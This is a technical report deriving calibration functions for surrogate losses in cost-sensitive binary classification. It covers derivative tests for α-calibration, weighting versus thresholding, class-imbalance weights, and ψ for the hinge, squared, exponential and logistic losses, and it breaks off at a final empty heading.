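# Calibration functions for surrogate losses in cost-sensitive classification: how excess surrogate risk bounds excess cost-sensitive risk

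## The problem: unequal error costs, surrogate losses and excess risk

Binary classification assigns each input one of two labels, positive or negative. In cost-sensitive classification, the two possible mistakes have different costs. A screening programme that misses a tumour does more harm than one that calls back a healthy patient, so its classifier should allow many false alarms to avoid a few misses. Learning algorithms seldom minimise the cost of mistakes directly, because the computation is too hard. Instead, they minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise, in the expectation that the cost will fall with it. A calibration function makes this expectation precise by bounding how far a classifier's cost lies above the lowest possible cost, given how far its surrogate loss lies above the lowest possible surrogate loss.

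Suppose a missed positive costs 0.9, a false alarm costs 0.1 and a correct decision costs nothing. The unit does not matter, so costs of 90 euros for a miss and 10 euros for a false alarm define the same problem.

### From a cost matrix to one threshold

In general there are four costs, since correct decisions can have costs or benefits too. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) arranged them in a two-by-two matrix, where c(i, j) is the cost of predicting i when the true class is j, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Elkan requires each mistake to cost more than the correct decision for the same true class, so that c(1,0) > c(0,0) and c(0,1) > c(1,1). If only one of these conditions fails, the same prediction is optimal for every input.

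Let η(x) be the probability that the label is positive given the input x, or η for short. Predicting positive then has expected cost ηc(1,1) + (1−η)c(1,0), and predicting negative has expected cost ηc(0,1) + (1−η)c(0,0). Call the extra cost of a false alarm a = c(1,0) − c(0,0) and the extra cost of a miss b = c(0,1) − c(1,1). Subtracting one expected cost from the other, positive is the cheaper prediction exactly when ηb > (1−η)a, which rearranges to

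η > a / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the cost parameter α. Dividing a and b by their sum gives a false positive the cost α and a false negative the cost 1−α, so one number now specifies the whole matrix. The best rule predicts positive when η exceeds α. At η = α the two predictions have the same expected cost.

The reduction also preserves differences in cost, up to a factor of a + b. Under the original matrix, a decision costs (a + b) times its cost in the reduced problem, plus ηc(1,1) + (1−η)c(0,0), which is the same for every decision. An avoidable cost of 0.01 in the reduced problem is therefore 0.01(a + b) in the original units.

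Elkan's criticism of the well-known cost matrix for the German credit dataset illustrates this. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 otherwise. Elkan objected that a refusal produces the same cash flow whoever the applicant is, so the two refusal entries should be equal. If both are set to 0, lending to a good customer has a cost of −1 and lending to a defaulter still has a cost of 5. This correction changes the bank's total cost. But with "will default" as the positive label, both matrices have a = 1 and b = 5, hence α = 1/6, so the optimal decisions are the same.

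In the running example, α = 0.1. An applicant, patient or payment with η = 0.3 is more likely negative than positive, but positive is still the right prediction because its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, compared with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for predicting negative. Using a single α assumes that the costs are the same for every input. In card fraud they vary, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment.

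### What a wrong decision adds to the risk

A classifier usually works through a score. A function f assigns a real number f(x) to each input, and the prediction is positive when that number is above zero. Scott (2012), in *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses*, counts a score of exactly zero as negative, a convention that has to be fixed one way or the other. Write the label Y as 1 or −1. The target risk of f is its expected misclassification cost,

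R(f) = E[(1−α)·1{Y = 1, f(X) ≤ 0} + α·1{Y = −1, f(X) > 0}],

where 1{…} equals one if the statement in braces holds and zero otherwise, and E averages over the population. With α = 1/2 this is half the error rate.

The conditional risk is the same expectation at one fixed input, as a function of η and the score t there:

C(η, t) = (1−α)η if t ≤ 0, and α(1−η) if t > 0.

Averaging C(η(X), f(X)) over the inputs gives R(f). Let R∗ be the lowest target risk that any measurable (a technical condition that excludes nothing of practical interest) function can achieve. R∗ is rarely zero, because the input seldom determines the label. The excess risk, or regret, is R(f) − R∗, the part of the cost that a better predictor could avoid.

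Excess risk has a simple exact form. The two values of the conditional risk differ by

(1−α)η − α(1−η) = η − αη − α + αη = η − α.

When η is above α, predicting positive is cheaper by η − α. When η is below α, predicting negative is cheaper by α − η. So a wrong decision at an input costs exactly |η − α| more than the right one, and a right decision has no excess at all. The score f(x) = η(x) − α makes the right decision everywhere, hence its risk is R∗, and averaging the conditional excess over the population gives

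R(f) − R∗ = E[ |η(X) − α| · 1{the decision at X is wrong} ].

"Wrong" means on the wrong side of the threshold, regardless of the actual label. If the threshold is below 0.3, predicting positive at η = 0.3 is right, even though the label will be negative with probability 0.7.

Suppose half of all inputs have η = 0.02, three in ten have η = 0.15 and two in ten have η = 0.6. A classifier tuned for accuracy predicts positive only for the last group. It differs from the optimal cost-sensitive classifier only on the middle group, so its excess risk is 0.3 × |0.15 − 0.1| = 0.015. Computing the target risks directly gives the same difference, 0.0575 − 0.0425. The classifier tuned for accuracy still has the lower error rate, at 13.5% compared with 34.5% for the optimal one.

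The identity also shows that a wrongly positive decision can add at most α = 0.1 to the conditional risk, when the input is certainly negative, while a wrongly negative decision can add as much as 0.9. Near the threshold, a mistake in either direction adds almost nothing.

### Why training uses a surrogate

Because the population is known only through a sample, we can't minimise the expected cost directly, but we can look for the f with the lowest average cost on the training data. This average is hard to minimise because it is a step function of the scores. It stays constant until a change to the model moves some example's score across zero, and then it jumps, so there is no slope for an algorithm to follow. For equal costs, *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) describes the minimisation as typically NP-hard, and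 no fast general algorithm is known for NP-hard problems.

The usual solution is to use a convex loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, which makes convex functions far easier to minimise. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, also point to a statistical benefit. For some very rich families of models, minimising a well-behaved surrogate on a sample comes with uniform guarantees on the risk, but minimising the sample's error count does not.

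Most standard surrogates are margin losses φ(v), where v = yt is the label times the score. A large positive v means a confident correct prediction, and a negative v means a mistake. For each common margin loss, Zhang derived the score that minimises the expected loss at an input with a given η.

| Loss | φ(v) | Typical use | Best score at η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1−v) | support vector machines | 1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 |
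| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−v)) | logistic regression | ln(η/(1−η)) |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers | ½ ln(η/(1−η)) |
| Squared | (1−v)² | least-squares classification | 2η − 1 |

All four best scores change sign at η = 1/2, which is correct for equal costs but not for α = 0.1. A common remedy is to weight the two labels by their costs, so that the loss is (1−α)φ(t) on a positive example and αφ(−t) on a negative one. At η = 0.3, the plain logistic loss has its best score at ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85, which gives a negative prediction. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the best score becomes ln(0.27/0.07) ≈ 1.35, which correctly gives a positive prediction.

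The alternative is to leave the loss unchanged and move the cut-off. For Bayesian and decision-tree learners, Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities from the unaltered training set, then comparing them with the threshold. The Python library scikit-learn has a tool for tuning the cut-off, which its documentation demonstrates on the problem in Elkan's paper. Moving the cut-off from 0 to ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 works for the plain logistic loss. No cut-off works for the plain hinge loss, because its best score is −1 at both η = 0.05 and η = 0.3, where the right decisions differ.

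A general surrogate L assigns loss L₁(t) to a positive example and L₋₁(t) to a negative one. The surrogate risk R_L(f) is the expected value of L(Y, f(X)), and its conditional version is C_L(η, t) = ηL₁(t) + (1−η)L₋₁(t). The excess surrogate risk is R_L(f) − R_L∗, where R_L∗ is the lowest surrogate risk that any measurable function can reach.

### The promise of a calibration function

A calibration function ψ links the two kinds of excess:

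ψ(R(f) − R∗) ≤ R_L(f) − R_L∗.

The inequality holds for every measurable f and every distribution of the data, but it is useful only if ψ is positive everywhere except at zero. Scott proved that ψ has this property exactly when L is α-calibrated, meaning that whenever η differs from α, every score on the wrong side of zero (zero itself included) has a conditional surrogate risk at least some fixed positive amount above the minimum. One can then invert ψ to get an upper bound on the excess cost. For most convex losses, one can check α-calibration from the derivatives at zero.

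The shape of ψ determines how tight that bound is. With equal costs, Zhang's results bound the excess error rate by the excess hinge risk for the hinge loss, and by the square root of the excess squared-loss risk for the squared loss. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.01 for the hinge loss and at most 0.1 for the squared loss. This alone does not make the hinge loss the better choice, because an excess risk of 0.01 may be much harder to reach with one loss than with the other.

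An older and cruder argument for surrogates is that they are upper bounds on the cost. The hinge, exponential and squared losses are all at least 1 whenever v ≤ 0, and so is the logistic loss divided by ln 2. When each loss is weighted by the costs, R(f) ≤ R_L(f), so reducing R_L(f) lowers an upper bound on R(f).

The trouble is that the surrogate risk has a floor of its own. Take a population in which every input has η = 0.3, with α = 0.1 and the weighted hinge loss. The conditional surrogate risk is

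0.27·max(0, 1−t) + 0.07·max(0, 1+t),

with a minimum of 0.14 at t = 1. The lowest possible cost is 0.07. So even at the perfect score, the upper-bound argument certifies a cost of at most 0.14 and leaves room for an excess of 0.07 that does not exist. Scott's formulas give ψ(ε) = ε for this loss. At t = 0.9 the surrogate risk is 0.16 and its excess is 0.02, hence the excess cost is at most 0.02; at t = 1 the bound is zero. What the upper bound has in its favour is that it needs only R_L(f), which one can estimate from fresh data, whereas R_L∗ is normally unknown. But fresh data would also allow a direct estimate of the cost.

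Even if a surrogate loss lies above the cost, its best score may not have the right sign. Bartlett and colleagues constructed a strictly convex, decreasing loss, equal to e^(−2v) for v ≤ 0 and to e^(−v) for v > 0, that lies above the error count everywhere. Because its slope changes abruptly at zero, the best score is zero for every input with η between 1/3 and 2/3, so even exact minimisation does not distinguish η = 0.4 from η = 0.6. Conversely, they showed that any margin loss calibrated for equal costs becomes an upper bound on the error count when multiplied by some constant.

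### Convexity and the biconjugate

We start building ψ at a single input. Let the pointwise calibration function ν(ε) be the smallest excess in conditional surrogate risk compatible with a wrong decision that costs ε at that input. The bound that ν gives at each input can fail for the whole population once we average over inputs.

Bartlett and colleagues give a discontinuous loss that shows the problem. With equal costs and ε measured in error rate, its pointwise function is the smaller of 4ε and (5ε + 1)/2. The function is concave, rising from 0 at ε = 0 to 4/3 at ε = 1/3, then less steeply to 3 at ε = 1. If half the population has an excess error of 0 and the other half an excess error of 1, each with the smallest surrogate excess allowed, the average excess error is 0.5 and the average surrogate excess is 1.5. But the function equals 1.75 at 0.5, so using it directly as a lower bound on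 the average surrogate excess would give a false inequality.

A string pulled up tight under the graph of ν follows the curve wherever it is bowl-shaped and runs straight beneath every bulge. Here the string is the line 3ε, whose height at 0.5 is 1.5, the average just computed. In general, it traces the largest closed convex function that lies nowhere above ν. ("Closed" only rules out an upward jump at an end of the interval.) The calibration function ψ is this function, called the biconjugate of ν and written ν∗∗ because applying a certain transformation to ν twice also produces it. Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality turns a bound at each input into a bound on the averages, and choosing the largest such function keeps that bound as tight as possible. If ν is already convex, ψ and ν are the same.

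### The other meaning of "calibration"

In this report, calibration is a property of a loss function in relation to a cost parameter, and it doesn't depend on any trained model. Forecasters use the same word for a property of a model's outputs on a population. They call predicted probabilities calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases given a probability of 0.3 turn out positive. Neither property implies the other. The hinge loss is calibrated for equal costs, but Zhang points out that its scores cluster at 1 and −1 and don't reliably indicate the probability. Conversely, a model that assigns every input the overall frequency of positives has calibrated probabilities but cannot distinguish between inputs.

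### Where the theory came from

Zhang proved bounds of this kind for convex margin losses and equal costs, and remarked that different penalties for the two errors could call for a less symmetric formulation. Two years later Bartlett and colleagues removed the requirement of convexity, introduced the biconjugate construction of ψ, and showed that no larger function satisfies the inequality in general. Ingo Steinwart's *How to compare different loss functions and their risks* (2007) extended the approach to many learning problems. It covers unequal costs but, as Scott notes, only for margin losses. Scott extended the bounds to arbitrary losses and any α between 0 and 1 in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, a 2010 preprint whose journal version appeared in 2012. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) still uses the same form of inequality, with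 a function of the excess risk on the left and the excess surrogate risk on the right, and credits it to Zhang and to Bartlett and colleagues.

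## Checking that a surrogate loss matches the costs

If a surrogate loss is not α-calibrated, the surrogate risk can reach its minimum while the cost-sensitive risk stays above its own, however much data there is. So before computing any bound, we check that minimising the surrogate gives the right decision at every input.

### The gap H(η)

Take a single input with probability η of being positive. Let C_L∗(η) be the lowest conditional surrogate risk over all scores, and let C_L⁻(η) be the lowest over scores on the wrong side of zero, meaning t ≤ 0 when η > α and t ≥ 0 when η < α. Scott works with the difference

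H(η) = C_L⁻(η) − C_L∗(η).

The loss L is α-calibrated if H(η) > 0 for every η between 0 and 1 except α. At η = α, either decision is optimal and H(α) = 0.

The definition compares risks rather than the best scores themselves, because a best score may not exist. With the plain logistic loss and η = 1, the conditional risk ln(1 + e^(−t)) falls towards zero as t grows but never reaches it. The gap is still well defined. Every score at or below zero has a risk of at least ln 2, so H(1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

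A score of exactly zero counts as wrong whether the correct prediction is positive or negative. The kinked loss of Bartlett and colleagues has a best score of zero for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, so it is not calibrated for equal costs.

### The derivative test

For convex losses, two slopes settle the matter. Suppose L₁ and L₋₁ are convex and differentiable at zero. Scott proved that L is α-calibrated if and only if

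L₁′(0) < 0, L₋₁′(0) > 0 and αL₁′(0) + (1−α)L₋₁′(0) = 0.

For the proof, write s(η) = ηL₁′(0) + (1−η)L₋₁′(0). This is the slope of the conditional risk at a score of zero. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for every score t

C_L(η, t) ≥ C_L(η, 0) + s(η)t.

When η > α, the wrong scores are t ≤ 0. If s(η) < 0, then s(η)t ≥ 0 for every wrong score, so none has a lower risk than the score zero. A small positive score does have a lower risk, because the slope at zero is negative, and hence H(η) > 0. If s(η) ≥ 0, then s(η)t ≥ 0 for every positive t, so no positive score has a lower risk than zero. The infimum of the risk over the wrong scores then equals the infimum over all scores, and H(η) = 0. So for η > α, H(η) is positive exactly when s(η) is negative. By the symmetric argument, for η < α, H(η) is positive exactly when s(η) is positive.

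The three conditions hold exactly when s has these signs. As a function of η, s is a straight line from L₋₁′(0) at η = 0 to L₁′(0) at η = 1. If the three conditions hold, the line starts above zero, crosses zero at α and ends below it, so s has the right sign everywhere. Conversely, if s has the right sign everywhere, its values at η = 0 and η = 1 give the first two conditions, and continuity gives the third, s(α) = 0.

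Solving the third condition for α gives a convenient form of the test:

α = L₋₁′(0) / (L₋₁′(0) − L₁′(0)).

A convex loss whose slopes have the right signs is therefore calibrated for exactly one cost parameter.

In the running example, α = 0.1. The plain logistic loss has slopes −1/2 and 1/2 at zero, for positive and negative examples respectively. It fails the third condition because 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.4, not zero. The loss is calibrated for α = 1/2, so even a perfectly trained model makes the wrong decision on every input with η between 0.1 and 0.5. Weighting the positive examples by 0.9 and the negative ones by 0.1 changes the slopes to −0.45 and 0.05. The weighted loss meets the condition, since 0.1 × (−0.45) + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.

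The test also catches the easy mistake of swapping the two weights. A false positive is a mistake on a negative example, so its cost α should weight the negative examples. With the weights swapped, the slopes are −0.05 and 0.45, and the loss is calibrated for α = 0.9 instead of the intended 0.1.

In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend this test to training objectives that combine a surrogate for accuracy with a surrogate for fairness, which penalises disparities between demographic groups. They found that whether such an objective leads to the right decisions depends on how the two surrogates interact, not only on each one separately.

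### Weighting the loss or moving the threshold

Weighting by the costs works for any loss calibrated for equal costs, convex or not. Let L be such a loss, and let L_α have the positive part (1−α)L₁ and the negative part αL₋₁. Its conditional risk is

(1−α)ηL₁(t) + α(1−η)L₋₁(t) = w·C_L(ϑ, t),

where w = (1−α)η + α(1−η) and ϑ = (1−α)η/w. In other words, the weighted loss at an input with probability η behaves like the original loss at an input with probability ϑ, up to the positive factor w. And because

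2ϑ − 1 = [(1−α)η − α(1−η)]/w = (η − α)/w,

ϑ is above 1/2 exactly when η is above α. The wrong side is thus the same in both problems, and H for the weighted loss is w times the original H at ϑ. One is positive whenever the other is. At η = 0.3 in the running example, ϑ = 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79, so the original loss now treats an input that is probably negative as one that is probably positive.

Resampling the training set has the same effect on average. Elkan derived the factor by which to multiply the number of negative examples so that a learner with threshold p₀ makes the decisions appropriate to threshold α. It is

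[α/(1−α)] × [(1−p₀)/p₀],

which is 1/9 for α = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.5. One can give each negative example a weight of 1/9, or keep a random ninth of them, at the price of discarding data. Not every learner responds to such changes, however. Elkan proved that if a decision-tree algorithm chooses its splits by a particular square-root criterion, the class proportions have no effect on the choice. With other criteria, such as entropy, they do have an effect, but Elkan describes it as usually small.

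The other correct route is to train on an unweighted loss and move the cut-off. Moving it from 0 to t₀ is equivalent to shifting the loss along the score axis, so for a convex loss the derivative test applies with the slopes taken at t₀. For the plain logistic loss, this gives α = 1/(1 + e^(−t₀)), the usual conversion from a score to a probability, so α = 0.1 requires a cut-off of about −2.2. The plain hinge loss has slopes of −1 and 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, so every cut-off in that range corresponds to α = 1/2.

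This second route depends on good probability estimates. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a fixed cost threshold gives no guarantee on error rates in finite samples when the estimates are overconfident. For naive Bayes, a classifier that assumes the input's attributes are independent within each class, Elkan advises finding the cut-off empirically instead of using α. The classifier's probabilities tend to be too extreme, but it usually ranks inputs in the right order. The advantage of this route is that a change in the costs requires a new cut-off but no retraining.

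Weighting and thresholding lead to the same decisions with unlimited data and an unrestricted model class. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) proved in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* that the decisions can differ when the model class is small.

### Why doing both is wrong

A model trained on the weighted logistic loss outputs a number between 0 and 1. Finocchiaro and colleagues note that this number estimates ϑ = (1−α)η/((1−α)η + α(1−η)), although it is easily mistaken for η, the probability of a positive. Because ϑ already includes the costs, the right threshold is 1/2, and comparing the output with α would count the costs twice.

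Odds make the size of the error plain. The odds of ϑ are (1−α)/α times the odds of η, so ϑ > α means

η/(1−η) > [α/(1−α)]².

For α = 0.1 the right-hand side is 1/81, so the classifier predicts positive whenever η exceeds 1/82, about 0.012. This threshold would be correct if a miss cost 81 times as much as a false alarm, but the actual ratio is 9.

In the earlier population, half of the inputs have η = 0.02, three in ten have η = 0.15 and two in ten have η = 0.6. The doubly adjusted classifier predicts positive for everyone, which is a mistake for the first group, so its excess risk is 0.5 × |0.02 − 0.1| = 0.04. This is higher than the excess risk of 0.015 for the classifier tuned for accuracy, which ignored the costs.

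Splitting the adjustment between the two routes is legitimate. If positives have r times the weight of negatives, the correct threshold τ on the output satisfies τ/(1−τ) = r·α/(1−α). For α = 0.1:

| Weight of a positive relative to a negative | Threshold on the output | Resulting threshold on η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (costs ignored) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
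| 9 | 0.1 | 0.012 (costs counted twice) |

Someone who needs actual probabilities from a weighted model can divide the output's odds by r to recover the odds of η. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) derives this kind of correction for any number of classes, covering both reweighting and resampling.

### Uneven margins

Practitioners have also changed the shape of the loss for one class. An uneven margin loss uses φ(t) for positive examples and βφ(−γt) for negative ones, with β and γ positive. Variants exist for the perceptron, boosting and support vector machines, mostly as heuristics for unequal costs or rare classes. The parameter γ rescales the scores of negative examples. With the hinge loss, a positive example stops contributing to the loss once its score reaches 1, and a negative example stops once its score falls to −1/γ, which is −1/3 when γ = 3.

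Adding the cost weights gives (1−α)φ(t) for positives and αβφ(−γt) for negatives. If φ is convex and differentiable at zero, the derivative test applies. The slopes at zero are

L₁′(0) = (1−α)φ′(0) and L₋₁′(0) = −αβγφ′(0),

where the chain rule supplies the factor −γ. The first two conditions both reduce to φ′(0) < 0. The third becomes

α(1−α)φ′(0)(1 − βγ) = 0.

None of α, 1−α and φ′(0) is zero, so βγ must equal 1. The loss is α-calibrated exactly when φ′(0) < 0 and β = 1/γ.

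Without this correction, the loss is calibrated for the wrong costs. If γ = 3 and β = 1 in the running example, the slopes are in the ratio −0.9 to 0.3, and the loss is calibrated for α = 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. In the three-group population, the middle group with η = 0.15 then gets a negative prediction, which adds 0.015 to the cost, the same as training for accuracy would. Setting β = 1/3 returns the threshold to 0.1.

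Scott points out that one published version of the support vector machine leaves β and γ both free, so the condition removes a parameter from the search. It also means that one can tune γ to the data without changing the costs. How much tuning can help is less clear. For the exponential loss with β = 1/γ, the best score is

[1/(1+γ)]·ln[(1−α)η/(α(1−η))],

so γ only rescales it and leaves every decision unchanged. Any improvement in the decisions must then come from the limits of the sample, the model class or the optimisation.

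### Weights for class imbalance

When positives are rare, people often give them extra weight so that the two classes count equally in training. If a fraction π of the population is positive, this means weights of 1/π for positives and 1/(1−π) for negatives. Applied to a margin loss that is convex, with φ′(0) < 0, these weights make the loss calibrated for

α = [1/(1−π)] / [1/π + 1/(1−π)] = π.

Balancing the classes thus sets the threshold at the frequency of positives, whatever the mistakes cost. Suppose one payment in 500 is fraudulent and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The balanced loss leads to an alarm for every payment with more than a 0.2% chance of fraud, but the costs justify an alarm only above 10%. In the three-group population, the balanced threshold is instead too high. It equals π = 0.175, so the middle group, with η = 0.15, wrongly gets a negative prediction.

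Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, showed that balanced weights are suited to maximising the average of a classifier's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. This is a reasonable goal when nobody can state the costs, but it coincides with minimising the cost only if α equals π.

Tuning the weights by trial and error does not solve the problem if the tuning score differs from the cost. Scott remarks that the weight that performs best on imbalanced data need not equal the desired cost parameter. The derivative test depends on α and two slopes but not on the class frequencies, so a rare class does not by itself require a correction.

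Class weights can correct for a training sample whose class proportions differ from the population's. If a bank keeps every fraudulent payment but only one legitimate payment in a hundred, each legitimate payment should have a weight of 100 to restore the true mix. Each payment's weight is then multiplied by its cost weight. This assumes that the sampling changed only the class proportions, not the kinds of cases within each class.

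### A loss that defeats the derivative test

The derivative test can fail when the loss is not convex, because its proof uses convexity to infer the behaviour of the whole curve from its slope at zero. Scott's uneven sigmoid loss is an example. It uses φ(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and is not convex, with γ = 2 and β = 1/2. The slopes at zero are L₁′(0) = −1/4 and L₋₁′(0) = 1/4, so the test would give α = 1/2, but the correct value is (3 + 4√2)/23 ≈ 0.376.

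To see where this number comes from, write z = e^t. The conditional risk is

C_L(η, t) = η/(1+z) + ½(1−η)·z²/(1+z²).

As t grows, it approaches (1−η)/2. Subtracting this limit and combining the fractions gives

C_L(η, t) − (1−η)/2 = [2ηz² − (1−η)z + 3η − 1] / [2(1+z)(1+z²)].

The denominator is positive, so a finite score has lower risk than the limit exactly when the quadratic in the numerator is negative. Its discriminant is (1−η)² − 8η(3η−1) = 1 + 6η − 23η², which is positive when η is below (3 + 4√2)/23 and negative when η is above it.

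For η above this value, the quadratic is positive for every z, so the risk is lowest in the limit of large positive scores. Scores at or below zero have a risk at least a fixed amount above that limit. For η below this value, some finite score has a lower risk than the limit. Scott shows that the curve then has a single local minimum, at a negative score, which must be the lowest point. Scores at or above zero have a risk at least a fixed amount above that minimum. The sign of the best score therefore switches from negative to positive at η ≈ 0.376, and the loss is calibrated only for α equal to this value.

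At η = 0.4, the slope at a score of zero leads away from the lowest risk. The risk is 0.350 at zero and falls as the score becomes negative, reaching a local minimum of 0.326 near t = −0.78. At positive scores, it rises over a hump and then falls towards 0.300. An optimiser that started at zero and took small steps downhill would therefore end at the local minimum.

The usual cost weights don't remove the discrepancy. Multiplying the positive part of this loss by 0.9 and the negative part by 0.1 makes it calibrated for α ≈ 0.063, not for 0.1. To convert a loss calibrated for α₀ into one calibrated for α, one multiplies the positive part by α₀(1−α) and the negative part by (1−α₀)α. Here the weights are about 0.339 and 0.062. Scott found that every γ has its own α₀, which one can compute numerically, so the same correction works for every loss in the family.

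### Two definitions of calibration

Steinwart defines calibration through small errors instead of a gap. For cost-sensitive classification, the condition is that for every ε > 0 and every η there is some δ > 0 such that

C_L(η, t) − C_L∗(η) < δ implies C(η, t) − C∗(η) < ε,

where C without a subscript is the conditional target risk and C∗(η) its minimum. A score that is nearly optimal for the surrogate must be nearly optimal for the cost.

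Any loss with H(η) > 0 for all η ≠ α satisfies this condition, but the converse can fail. Scott's counterexample uses the misclassification cost itself as the surrogate. It meets Steinwart's definition because δ = ε always works. But when η < α, the definition of H counts a score of zero as wrong, even though the classifier turns that score into a negative prediction, which is correct. The lowest risk among the scores counted as wrong therefore equals the overall minimum, so H(η) = 0.

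The two definitions disagree only because of the score zero, and they agree if L₁ and L₋₁ are continuous there. The risk at zero is then the limit of the risks at positive scores approaching zero, so including zero on the wrong side cannot lower the infimum. Under the same assumption, Scott proved that both definitions are equivalent to a seemingly stronger one, in which a single δ must work for all η. Convex functions that are finite on the whole real line are continuous, so all three definitions agree for convex surrogates.

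## Computing the pointwise calibration function

For a calibrated loss, H(η) is positive whenever η differs from α. Its size determines how small the surrogate excess must be to rule out a mistake of a given cost. We calculate H first for equal costs, then convert the result to any α.

### The procedure

There are five steps.

1. Write down the conditional risk, C_L(η, t) = ηL₁(t) + (1−η)L₋₁(t).
2. Minimise it over all scores t to get C_L∗(η).
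3. Minimise it over the scores on the wrong side of zero to get C_L⁻(η).
4. Subtract to get H(η) = C_L⁻(η) − C_L∗(η).
5. A wrong decision costs ε when η is α + ε or α − ε. Take the smaller of H(α+ε) and H(α−ε), or the only one that exists if the other value of η lies outside the range from 0 to 1. The result is ν(ε).

When α = 0.1, both η = α − ε and η = α + ε lie in [0, 1] for ε up to 0.1. For larger ε, up to 0.9, only η = α + ε does.

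If the loss is convex and calibrated, step 3 needs no minimisation. The tangent argument behind the derivative test showed that no wrong score has a lower risk than the score zero, so

C_L⁻(η) = ηL₁(0) + (1−η)L₋₁(0).

The worst case for the bound is therefore a score that is only just on the wrong side.

For other losses, this shortcut can give a false bound. One example is the uneven sigmoid loss from the previous section, which is calibrated for α ≈ 0.376. At η = 0.35, the right prediction is negative, so the wrong scores are those at or above zero. The risk is 0.3375 at zero but falls to 0.325 as the score grows, so 0.325 is the correct value for step 3. The lowest risk over all scores is about 0.295, so H(0.35) ≈ 0.030, whereas the shortcut would give 0.043.

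For a continuous loss, ν is the largest lower bound on the excess surrogate risk at a single input. Given ε, take the η selected in step 5 and a wrong score whose risk is arbitrarily close to C_L⁻(η). The excess cost-sensitive risk is then ε, and the excess surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to ν(ε). Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, call the equal-cost version the "maximum calibration function".

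H(α) must be zero, so any formula for H can be checked by substituting η = α. Scott's formula for the exponential loss fails this check because it is printed with a plus sign where there should be a minus. With the same margin for both classes, the printed formula gives H(1/2) = 1 instead of 0. A formula for convex margin losses in Ávila Pires and Szepesvári has the same kind of sign error.

### Four losses at equal costs

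With equal costs, we usually count mistakes rather than costs. A wrong decision at η raises the conditional error rate by |2η − 1|, which is twice the excess cost ε at α = 1/2. We call this increase v (earlier, v stood for the margin yt). A margin loss treats the two labels symmetrically, so H(η) = H(1−η), and the two candidates in step 5 are equal. We therefore only need to compute H at η = (1+v)/2, and we write ψ₀(v) for the result.

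All four losses in the table of common surrogates are convex and pass the derivative test for α = 1/2. At a score of zero, the conditional risk is φ(0) for every η, which is ln 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the other three. We then only need the lowest conditional risk over all scores, which we can compute from the minimizing scores in the same table.

For the hinge loss at η = (1+v)/2, the conditional risk is minimized at score 1, where it equals 2(1−η) = 1 − v. The conditional risk at score 0 is 1, so ψ₀(v) = 1 − (1 − v) = v.

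For the **squared loss**, η(1−t)² + (1−η)(1+t)² expands to 1 + t² − 2(2η−1)t. The minimum is at t = 2η − 1 and equals 1 − (2η−1)² = 1 − v², so ψ₀(v) = v².

For the exponential loss, the score t that minimizes the conditional risk ηe^(−t) + (1−η)e^t makes both terms equal to √(η(1−η)), so the minimum risk is 2√(η(1−η)). Substituting η = (1+v)/2 turns this into √(1−v²), which gives ψ₀(v) = 1 − √(1−v²).

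**Logistic.** The best score is ln(η/(1−η)), where 1 + e^(−t) = 1/η and 1 + e^t = 1/(1−η). The lowest risk is therefore −η ln η − (1−η) ln(1−η), the entropy of the label. Subtracting it from ln 2 and substituting η = (1+v)/2 gives

ψ₀(v) = ln 2 + ((1+v)/2)·ln((1+v)/2) + ((1−v)/2)·ln((1−v)/2).

The two logarithms contribute −ln 2 between them, which cancels the first term and leaves the expression in the table.

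| Loss | Lowest conditional risk | ψ₀(v) | Largest excess error rate at surrogate excess 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 min(η, 1−η) | v | 0.010 |
| Squared | 4η(1−η) | v² | 0.100 |
| Exponential | 2√(η(1−η)) | 1 − √(1−v²) | 0.141 |
| Logistic | −η ln η − (1−η) ln(1−η) | ((1+v)/2) ln(1+v) + ((1−v)/2) ln(1−v) | 0.141 |

The logistic calibration function ψ₀ has no simple inverse. The textbook chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions* gives the bounds v²/2 ≤ ψ₀(v) ≤ v² ln 2, which are often good enough. The lower bound is accurate for small v. When the excess logistic risk is 0.01, it limits the excess error rate to √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1414, while inverting ψ₀ exactly gives a limit of 0.1412.

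All four functions are convex, and the function is always convex for convex calibrated losses. For these losses, it equals the conditional risk at a score of zero minus the optimal conditional risk C_L∗. The conditional risk at any fixed score is affine in η, so C_L∗, the infimum over scores, is concave. An affine function minus a concave function is convex.

### From equal costs to any α

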